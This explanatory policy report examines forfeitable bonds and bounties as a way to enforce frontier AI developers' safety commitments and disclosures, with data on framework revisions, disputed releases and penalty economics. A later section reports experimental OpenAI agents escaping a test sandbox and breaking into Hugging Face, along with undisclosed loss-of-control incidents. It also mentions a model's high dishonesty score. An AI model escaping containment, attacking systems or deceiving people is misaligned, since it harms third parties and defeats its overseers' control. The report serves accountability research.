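# Forfeitable bonds and bounties for frontier AI developers' safety claims

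## What would it mean for an AI developer to put money behind a safety claim?

A forfeitable bond for AI safety claims is a proposed arrangement in which a company that builds very capable AI models sets money aside, and loses some or all of it if someone proves that the company broke a stated safety promise or misreported a safety test. Whoever supplied the proof receives part of the lost money. Building contractors and mine operators already post bonds, and some governments already pay people who expose fraud. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer is known to have posted a bond on its safety claims, and no known law requires one.

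### What developers publish about safety

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. California's frontier AI law, *SB 53* (2025), defines them more precisely by computing power. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

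Many of these companies publish a safety framework, which says how the company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks differ in name (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework) and in content. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the 12 frameworks that existed at the time. Nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections. Eight gave conditions under which the company would hold back a release, and ten described some form of oversight.

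The central promise in such a framework is usually conditional. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. Somebody therefore has to test the model for capability X, in what is called a dangerous-capability evaluation. In the primer's main example, the capability is coaching a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal experiment would give untrained people the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make the weapon, and see whether they did better than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes, such as laboratory work on a harmless stand-in organism or questions about biology and chemistry, which were the most common substitute when the primer appeared.

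These substitutes are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably could not do the real task either. But a model may also fail because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools. A reassuring result is only as reliable as the testing effort behind it, so developers' promises about who tests a model, and for how long, matter.

The developer reports the results in a system card, a document it publishes alongside the model. California law requires large developers to provide summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may use a system card for this, but the law does not require a document of that name.

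### Promises, facts and predictions

Here, a safety claim is any public statement a developer makes about safety. Frameworks and system cards contain many such claims, and some are much better suited to a bond than others.

A safety commitment is a promise about future conduct, such as giving outside testers access before a release. Whether the developer kept it can be checked from dates, access logs and emails as soon as the release happens.

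A statement of fact, such as a reported test score, is true or false on the day the developer publishes it, but it can be hard to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, gives the example of a claim that a training method produces refusals on 99% of jailbreak variants (prompts built to get around a model's refusals). Checking that figure requires the jailbreaks, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model, but developers typically withhold the jailbreaks and leave out the scoring rules. A developer would therefore risk losing a bond behind such a figure only if an insider talked or if the developer also had to open the test to inspection.

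A prediction is a claim about outcomes, such as that the model will not help anyone carry out a biological attack or that the safeguards will hold. The same position paper counts claims about remaining risk and the adequacy of protections among the safety claims that matter for public decisions. But a careful prediction can turn out wrong, and a reckless one can go undetected for years because no disaster happens. Taking money from developers whenever their predictions failed would punish those who were honest but unlucky as well as those who acted in bad faith. The scheme examined here therefore attaches money to conduct and to facts. It applies to a prediction only through the facts offered in support of it. A developer would lose nothing for having judged a model safe, but could lose its bond for misdescribing the tests on which it based that judgment.

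A bond needs to cover both a developer's commitments and its statements of fact. A promise such as "if capability X, then protections Y" binds the developer only once a test has shown the capability. If the bond covered only the promise, the developer could report that the test had found nothing and never have to provide the protections.

### Twenty days promised, five given

This report uses one invented example throughout. A developer promises in its safety framework that outside evaluators will have 20 working days with each new model before release. It gives them five working days with its next model, then releases it and states in the system card that the external evaluation was completed as planned.

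The numbers in the invented example are based on real ones. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. Signatories also agree to bring in independent outside evaluators and give them adequate time, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged acceptable or no qualified evaluator can be found. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. A short window is a breach only if the developer promised a longer one, as the invented developer did.

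The missing fifteen days matter because evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. They can run public benchmarks and familiar attacks, but they usually lack the time to design a new test, adapt an old one or repeat a run that failed, so they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. A developer might have a good reason to cut the period short. A long window can delay a release, and the model may change so much over four weeks that the evaluators end up testing something other than what the public gets. The example leaves out motive because the promise was for 20 days and had no exception for good reasons.

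The developer has committed two separate wrongs: it broke a commitment about conduct, and then it published a misleading statement of fact. An accuser can prove both even if the model is harmless. The California Legislature drew the same distinction when it made a large developer's failure to follow its own framework one kind of violation and a materially false or misleading statement about compliance another. It excused such a statement if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

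The misleading sentence is the easier of the two wrongs to prevent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to state roughly how long their own safety teams had to consider the results before release, because in some past releases they had only a few hours or days. If the developer also had to state how long outside evaluators had, it would have to write "five working days" in its system card or lie. Writing "completed as planned" lets it argue that the plan had changed.

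### From published claim to refund or forfeit

With a bond in place, the case would run through five steps.

1. **The developer publishes the claim.** Next to it stands the trigger, the defined event that makes the bond payable. One trigger might be that outside evaluators had fewer than 20 working days of access before public release; another, that the system card misstated how much access they had.

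2. **The developer posts the money.** It can pay cash to a neutral holder. Or it can buy a surety bond, in which a third company, the surety, guarantees the payment and then recovers what it has paid from the developer. Either way, the money is committed before anyone knows whether the developer will keep its word.

3. **Someone alleges a breach.** In the example this could be an evaluator who lost access on the fifth day, an employee who saw the release calendar, or a journalist whom one of them told. The rules may require a challenger deposit, which the accuser puts down and loses if the allegation proves baseless.

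4. **An adjudicator decides.** This is a person or panel with one narrow question to answer: did the trigger occur? Here the access logs and the evaluators' contract would probably settle the first trigger in an afternoon, while the wording of the system card might take longer. Whether 20 days was a sensible number in the first place is none of the adjudicator's business.

5. **The holder refunds the money or divides it.** If the claim period ends with no breach proved, the developer gets its money back. If the adjudicator finds a breach, the holder pays a bounty to the person whose evidence proved it, covers the costs of the case, and gives the rest to a public purpose named in advance, such as independent safety testing.

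As an illustration, suppose a developer forfeits an entire $100 million bond. Under the terms, $20 million might go to the evaluator who came forward and $2 million to costs, leaving $78 million for the public purpose.

In the example, most of the money goes to a cause so that the developer actually loses it. There are no victims to pay, since nobody has been hurt, and if the accuser collected everything, a friend of the developer could bring the accusation and quietly hand the money back. A similar weakness comes up in *fine insured bounties as ai deterrent*, a post on the forum LessWrong that applies economist Robin Hanson's law-enforcement scheme to AI development: offenders who can turn themselves in simply pay the bounty to themselves.

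### How the bond and the bounty differ from their relatives

A forfeitable bond is money set aside or guaranteed in advance that the developer loses, in whole or part, if a stated breach is proven. A bounty is a reward for anyone, insider or outsider, whose evidence proves the breach. A bounty paid to an insider, usually as a share of the penalty, is called a whistleblower reward.

A developer commits the money for a bond before any breach, while a government has to impose and collect a fine afterwards. A bond can also fall due when nobody has lost anything, unlike damages, which compensate someone for a loss. Insurance moves a loss from the company to an insurer, but a bond is meant to leave it with the company, which is why a surety that pays out is entitled to recover the money from the company. These bonds can be confused with catastrophe bonds, described in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme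 AI Risk Tradeable*, where outside investors put up the money and stand to lose it if a disaster occurs.

The bounty most closely resembles a bug bounty, which a company pays to outsiders who find flaws in its product. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists competitive bug bounties among its security measures. A bug hunter gives the company useful information about its software, while a person claiming a bounty under a bond shows the public that the company's own account was false. *AI Safety Bounties*, a Rethink Priorities study of rewards for finding dangerous behaviour in AI systems, predicts that such rewards will do less good than bug bounties have done in cybersecurity, because flaws in AI systems are harder to fix quickly. It also raises the concern that the search itself could draw more harmful behaviour out of more capable models. Proving that a developer's 20 days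 were really five avoids that risk, because it requires checking dates and correspondence rather than eliciting dangerous behaviour from the model.

### What stands behind safety claims today

For now, most safety claims rest on reputation, and the advocacy group ARI says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed White House commitments on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January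 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, however, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

California goes further with SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe it as a law that trusts companies to design and disclose their own ways of managing risk and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, which is not much for companies of this size, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

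The developer that gave its evaluators five days would owe nothing under the White House pledges alone. In California, it might owe up to $1 million for departing from its framework and up to another $1 million for the sentence in its system card, but only if the Attorney General found out, chose to sue and won. The evaluator who brought the evidence would receive none of the money.

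## Have developers kept their safety commitments, and what happens when they do not?

Developers have often rewritten their safety commitments, which is lawful, and most changes to existing promises have loosened them. A bond would not pay out on a promise that the developer had openly withdrawn in a way the bond's terms allowed. Critics have also accused several companies of breaking promises still in force or misrepresenting their testing, but as of early December 2026 no court or regulator is known to have upheld such an accusation against a frontier developer.

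### How companies score

The broadest check on whether developers keep their promises covers an older set of pledges to the White House. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments on matters such as outside testing, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the companies' own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence on each. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

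The scores measure how much an outsider could confirm, which was about half. They do not show that companies broke the other 47% of their promises, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have guarded its weights well without disclosing how, perhaps for good security reasons. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. Some of them also do little model development, so the pledge on weights hardly applied to them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment, and a bond's trigger would have to do the same.

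A second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), graded what 12 safety frameworks promise against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding, since those industries have had decades to develop their practices, but a company that matched the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

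The wording is a bigger obstacle to accountability than the low totals. Most of the companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major decisions, including whether to pause development. None scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would accept. It would be almost impossible to prove that a company had broken a promise to consider pausing "as appropriate", even if the promise were backed by a $100 million bond.

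### Three in four changes to existing promises loosen them

Developers also revise their frameworks, and until recently nobody had counted the changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of 12 developers' frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published about its revisions (a changelog, an announcement or a marked-up copy). Seven developers had at least two labelled versions to compare. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions and counted a change as material if it altered any of six things, such as the commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

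A reader relying on a developer's own account of its changes would usually not learn what had changed. Developers provided accounts for eight of the 12 pairs, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of these, or 30%, which is Zhu's lenient figure for unidentified changes. For another 134, they mentioned the general class of commitment but not what had happened to it. Counting those as unidentified too gives the strict figure of 64%.

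In the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change. A developer that had promised evaluators 20 working days could drop that promise the same way, without ever breaking it.

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the developer loosened the commitment by weakening it, removing it, or moving it to another document or a non-binding section. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and if these are counted, loosened commitments make up a little under half of all material changes. The developers' own accounts of the changes failed to identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For instance, Google DeepMind had defined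 one danger threshold by reference to AI progress at about twice the rate of 2020–2024. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

The study has weaknesses. A Claude model did the first round of coding and three repeat runs, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled disputes, and no second person coded independently. The models agreed well with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. They agreed much less on whether a developer had announced a change fully or partly, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for tentative conclusions.

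The 64% depends on that distinction, so it is less reliable than the 30% and the 75%. It also falls to 49% if one counts changed sections of a framework instead of individual commitments. None of the figures shows that a developer meant to hide anything, and Zhu had no other industry to compare them with.

Current law does little to make revisions easier to track. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice asks for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A developer can satisfy either rule without listing each commitment it altered. Zhu proposes requiring such a list, which a marked-up copy would provide automatically.

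Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with altered text under the same web address or version label. In two of them, the changes were material. A bond's drafters would therefore have to specify the exact text it covers and decide what happens when the developer amends that text, which is discussed in a later section.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

The best-known revision is Anthropic's. The company had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. It dropped that unilateral commitment in version 3.0, published in February 2026.

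Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said another reason for the change was that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while rivals kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

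Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted something like this in July 2024. They argued that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* is written from the perspective of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies. Gallagher agrees with Anthropic that a promise binding only one company puts it at a disadvantage, but concludes that the standards should bind every company and be written by someone outside the companies.

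Gallagher also objects to how Anthropic prepared for SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. This document defined levels of risk but attached no binding protections to them. The more detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law does not cover. If Gallagher is right about this division, Anthropic could drop the pause from its voluntary policy without risking a fine under SB 53.

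Zhu notes that Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments. The smaller changes were harder to see. Anthropic published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, its largest. Its account omitted 27 of the 86 material changes and only partly identified another 31. One omitted change was the removal of a promise to maintain a list of further capabilities that might call for stronger safeguards.

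Both of Anthropic's reasons create difficulties for a bond. Kaplan's argument implies that a company posting one voluntarily would take on a cost its rivals had avoided. Karnofsky's raises a harder problem, because a developer that would lose its bond for failing to pause has another reason to report that its model lacks the dangerous capability. The bond could also cover the test report, but that helps only if someone outside the company can check the report. A promise to give evaluators access avoids most of these problems, because keeping it takes a few weeks and it applies without anyone having to declare a model dangerous.

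### Three disputed releases

Gallagher describes disputes in which xAI, OpenAI and Google were accused of breaking promises that still stood, rather than of changing them. The Midas Project pursued these cases itself, so the account is largely the accuser's, though it includes the companies' replies.

xAI's is the simplest because part of it concerns a date. The company published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. The August version promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company replied that this was a coding model and the limit did not apply to it. Gallagher answers that a model acting on its own as a coding agent may carry more risk of escaping control,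 not less. That may be right, but an adjudicator would first ask whether the framework exempted coding models. xAI was disputing the reach of its rule and not the score. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%, just inside the limit, which could reflect a more honest model or one tuned to pass.

OpenAI and the Midas Project disagree about what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. In its defence, OpenAI said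 that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The admission on page 29 makes it harder to accuse OpenAI of lying about its safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the company kept its promise. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the safeguards depend on a capability that OpenAI cannot reliably measure, and the promise may never take effect.

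Google's case is about missing test results. On February 12, 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When asked whether it had published any, Google said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that it had run further evaluations, which had shown that Deep Think was safe to release.

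Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the Deep Think update, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, Google's first reply was false, but the inference rests on timing and performance, and only Google's records could confirm it. Google's critics also wanted it to publish its evaluation results, but the sentence Gallagher quotes commits Google only to evaluate. A bond on that commitment would need to include a right to inspect the records.

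### California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public

The most serious allegation of false assurances is now before a court. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November.

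In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. But the state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

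Those two numbers show that OpenAI made a false statement only if it presented the 27 as a full count. Otherwise they show an omission, which a bond would cover only if the developer had promised to disclose every incident. The claim of constant oversight would be easier to test, by checking whether monitoring logs exist for the period.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

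Other states have challenged assurances made to ordinary users. According to Fortune (2026), Florida sued OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection law, alleging that the company falsely told users ChatGPT was safe. Boone counts at least eight states with suits over the chatbot's alleged harms. These cases concern injuries to users more than the dangerous-capability tests behind a release, but they show that a state can challenge a safety claim as a deceptive business practice without an AI-specific law.

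### What a breach costs today

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. Its penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, covers breaking a framework, making misleading statements, failing to publish a required document, and failing to report a serious incident, according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026). It remains legally unclear what counts as one violation of a framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, and the frameworks' loose wording adds to the uncertainty.

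New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois passed a law in the summer of 2026 that closely follows the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, a requirement that KPMG highlights. An auditor with access to release records could catch a shortened evaluation that no employee had reported.

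These laws mostly let companies decide what to promise. John Bailey defends that choice in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A bond on a developer's own claims would not answer that objection, because it could make a company keep a weak promise, but someone else would still have to demand a stronger one.

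The European Union's fines are much larger. Article 101 of its AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these providers since August 2026. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice and gives outside evaluators five days could have to explain to the Commission why five days was enough, even if it never promised 20.

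Enforcement has barely begun. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known penalty under SB 53 and no known EU fine for breaching the AI Act's safety duties for the most capable models. New York's law is not yet in force. California has sued OpenAI, but the title of its complaint cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. It also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates, either of which could cost the company far more than the penalties.

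The maximum American penalties are tiny relative to revenue. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, according to Gallagher. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would equal about 26 minutes of revenue at that rate, and New York's $3 million would equal about 80 minutes. A dozen maximum penalties in California would equal just over five hours of revenue. For a company that only just meets SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, one such penalty would be 0.2% of annual revenue, which is still small but 40 times the proportion for Anthropic. The EU's maximum rises with the size of the company. At 3% of turnover, it would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

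## When does a bond deter better than a fine or a lawsuit, and how large must it be?

A bond deters a breach when the developer expects to lose more by breaking its promise than it would gain. If cutting an evaluation short is worth $200 million to the developer, and there is about one chance in four that someone proves it, the bond has to be about $870 million. A fine of the same size would deter just as well if the state could collect it promptly, and it would not tie up the company's money. Bonds work better mainly where the law sets fines too low, where no law covers the promise, or where a developer wants outsiders to believe its promise.

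### How large the bond must be

The developer that promised outside evaluators 20 working days and gave them five can release its model three weeks early. This example assumes that its gain from the breach, G, is $200 million. All amounts and probabilities in the example are illustrative, but a gain of this size is plausible. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.15 billion in three weeks, so it would collect an extra $200 million if the new model raised sales by about a sixth. Extra costs would reduce the gain, and a lead over a rival could increase it.

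Let B be the bond and p the chance that someone proves a breach that has happened. A developer that breaks its promise gains G and loses pB on average. A developer that keeps its promise can still lose the bond if the adjudicator makes a mistake. If w is the chance of that, honest conduct costs wB on average. Keeping the promise pays at least as well as breaking it when −wB ≥ G − pB, which rearranges to:

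(p − w)B ≥ G

The smallest bond that deters is therefore G divided by (p − w). The table shows this minimum for a gain of $200 million, and what the bond would cost an honest developer that makes one bonded release a year. The capital cost assumes the developer gives up a 5% annual return on the money it hands to a neutral holder.

| Chance of proving a breach (p) | Chance of wrongful forfeiture (w) | Smallest bond that deters | Yearly cost of capital | Expected yearly loss from wrongful forfeiture |
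|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.02 | $345 million | $17.2 million | $6.9 million |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | $870 million | $43.5 million | $17.4 million |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | $2.5 billion | $125 million | $50 million |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | $1.33 billion | $66.7 million | $133 million |

With an $870 million bond, a company that had done nothing wrong would bear about $61 million a year in expected costs. The capital cost does not appear in the inequality because the developer pays it whether or not it keeps its promise, but it affects whether the developer will agree to post the bond.

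The required bond falls quickly as breaches become easier to prove. To prove a breach, someone has to notice it, come forward with evidence and persuade the adjudicator. If each of these three steps succeeds 63% of the time, the probability of proving a breach, p, is 0.25. Raising each success rate to 84% raises p to about 0.60 and cuts the required bond by more than half.

One could instead leave p low and make the bond enormous. Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that a tiny chance of a huge punishment is the cheapest way to deter crime, and Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, asked why employers do not treat their staff this way. In their simplest model, a worker posts a bond and forfeits it if caught shirking. The bond must be at least the gain from shirking divided by the chance of detection, and the employer spends nothing on extra monitoring.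 Real employers rarely ask workers for bonds and instead monitor them heavily. About 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and businesses spent roughly $12 billion a year on security.

Adjudicators make mistakes, which is one reason not to rely on a huge bond and a small chance of proof. As the chance that a dishonest developer forfeits the bond (p) falls towards the chance that an honest one does (w), the bond needed grows without limit. Once the two are equal, no bond works, because honest developers lose their money as often as dishonest ones. Nicita and Rizzolli (2014), in *In dubio pro reo*, trace the reasoning to Ivan Png, who showed in 1986 that missed offences make breaking the law more attractive and wrongful convictions make obeying it less so. In the simple model, the two errors harm deterrence equally. Rizzolli and Stanca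 (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, argue that wrongful convictions do more harm than missed offences when people dislike risk or losses. They found the same in experiments where participants chose whether to steal from one another.

Dickens and colleagues doubt that fear of mistakes explains why employers avoid bonds, since an employer could usually find a test that rarely flags innocent workers. They give more weight to courts' refusal to enforce penalties and to the resentment that harsh schemes cause. Both could also affect an AI developer's bond, but a low error rate would still be worth paying for, because raising the error rate w from 0.02 to 0.10 in the example adds more than $460 million to the bond.

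### What the same breach costs under a fine or a lawsuit

California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation would cost the developer $250,000 on average if p is 0.25, and $600,000 if p is 0.60. Even if the state were certain to win, the penalty would be 0.5% of the $200 million gain.

The European Union's maximum fine is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. That would remove the gain if p were about 0.35 and w stayed at 0.02. The Commission can impose less than the maximum, and its fines punish breaches of the AI Act, not of a company's own promises. But the comparison suggests that California's penalty fails to deter because it is too small, and that a much larger one could work.

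A lawsuit for damages has a different weakness. It usually needs a victim, and cutting an evaluation short does not by itself create one. If the model later injured someone, that person would have difficulty proving negligence. The law professor Gabriel Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that, under the negligence rules that clearly apply to AI today, a plaintiff has to prove that the developer skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. Here, that would mean showing what the evaluators would have found in the missing 15 days.

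The harm might also exceed what the developer can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person treats the damage as if it were only $30,000, because they can't lose more than that. Similarly, an electric utility worth $100 million has too little reason to hesitate before building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, or to spend money on running it safely.

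Liability insurance does not necessarily help. The person with $30,000 may reasonably decline to buy full cover, because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. If the law requires them to buy it and the insurer cannot see how careful they are, they may take less care than before, because the insurance now protects even their own $30,000.

Friedman (2025) applies the argument to AI developers in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If an AI system contributed to a disaster on that scale, the developer could not pay for the damage, and the threat of liability would stop growing once the damage exceeded the company's assets.

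A bond on a safety claim partly avoids this problem because its size depends on what the developer gains from a breach, not on the damage a model might do. Shavell's comparison of strict liability and negligence shows why that helps. Strict liability makes a party pay for every accident it causes, however careful it was, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it was careless. The negligence rule gives a stronger incentive because proper care removes the liability entirely instead of just making an accident less likely. It can therefore lead a party to take proper care even when its assets are less than the harm it might cause. A bond on conduct gives a similarly strong incentive because the developer can give its evaluators 20 days and, barring an adjudicator's mistake, get all its money back.

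The same reasoning weakens the usual argument for bonds, that a wrongdoer may be unable to pay by the time a penalty is due. A company with $20 billion in revenue could probably pay a penalty of $870 million.

### Hostages, warranties and honest developers

Economists have other reasons for taking money in advance. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) suggested that one way a government could deter bribery was to monitor officials and pay them enough that losing the job would cost more than a bribe was worth. This is expensive, but the government can recover the cost by charging new officials an entrance fee. An official dismissed for corruption loses the future high wages that the fee bought, so the fee works much like a forfeited bond. They also proposed letting enforcers share in the compensation that victims claim, which is closer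 to a bounty.

Their official has an employer that can set the terms, but a developer making a public promise often has nobody above it to do so and may have to offer the security itself. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, called such a security a hostage, and distinguished commitments that support a deal between two parties from threats, which belong to conflict and rivalry. A developer that voluntarily posts a bond is making such a commitment, which gives customers, governments or outside testers a reason to deal with it that a promise alone would not.

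*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) models a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then honour that trust or profit by abusing it. Without a hostage, the first player expects abuse and refuses, which leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Trust becomes reasonable if the second player can first post a hostage, something they lose if they abuse the trust, that is worth more than the profit from abuse. This condition is the inequality above with p equal to 1 and w equal to 0.

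In Raub's model only the player who posts the hostage can cheat, but in practice the holder may be tempted too. Parisi (2017) recounts Williamson's analogy of a besieged king who must hand over one of his two daughters and gives up the uglier, since his enemies will be less tempted to keep her. A good hostage matters a great deal to the giver and little to the holder. Cash is a poor hostage because everybody wants it. Dickens and colleagues show that sending forfeited money to a third party is not enough to prevent abuse. An employer who can only forfeit a worker's bond to the Red Cross can still threaten to do so unless the worker accepts lower pay. Similarly, a government agency that could forfeit an AI developer's bond at its own discretion could use that threat to extract concessions unrelated to safety. A narrow trigger and an independent adjudicator reduce that danger.

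Making the money worthless to everyone affected has a drawback. Raub reports that in laboratory experiments, people trust and cooperate much more when the hostage compensates them if things go wrong. This is a reason to spend most of a forfeited bond on something the public values, such as independent testing.

Outsiders may also be able to tell from a bond which developers are honest. Economists make the same argument about warranties. A long warranty costs a company little if its washing machines rarely break down and a lot if they often do, so the warranty gives buyers some evidence of the machine's reliability, even if they never make a claim.

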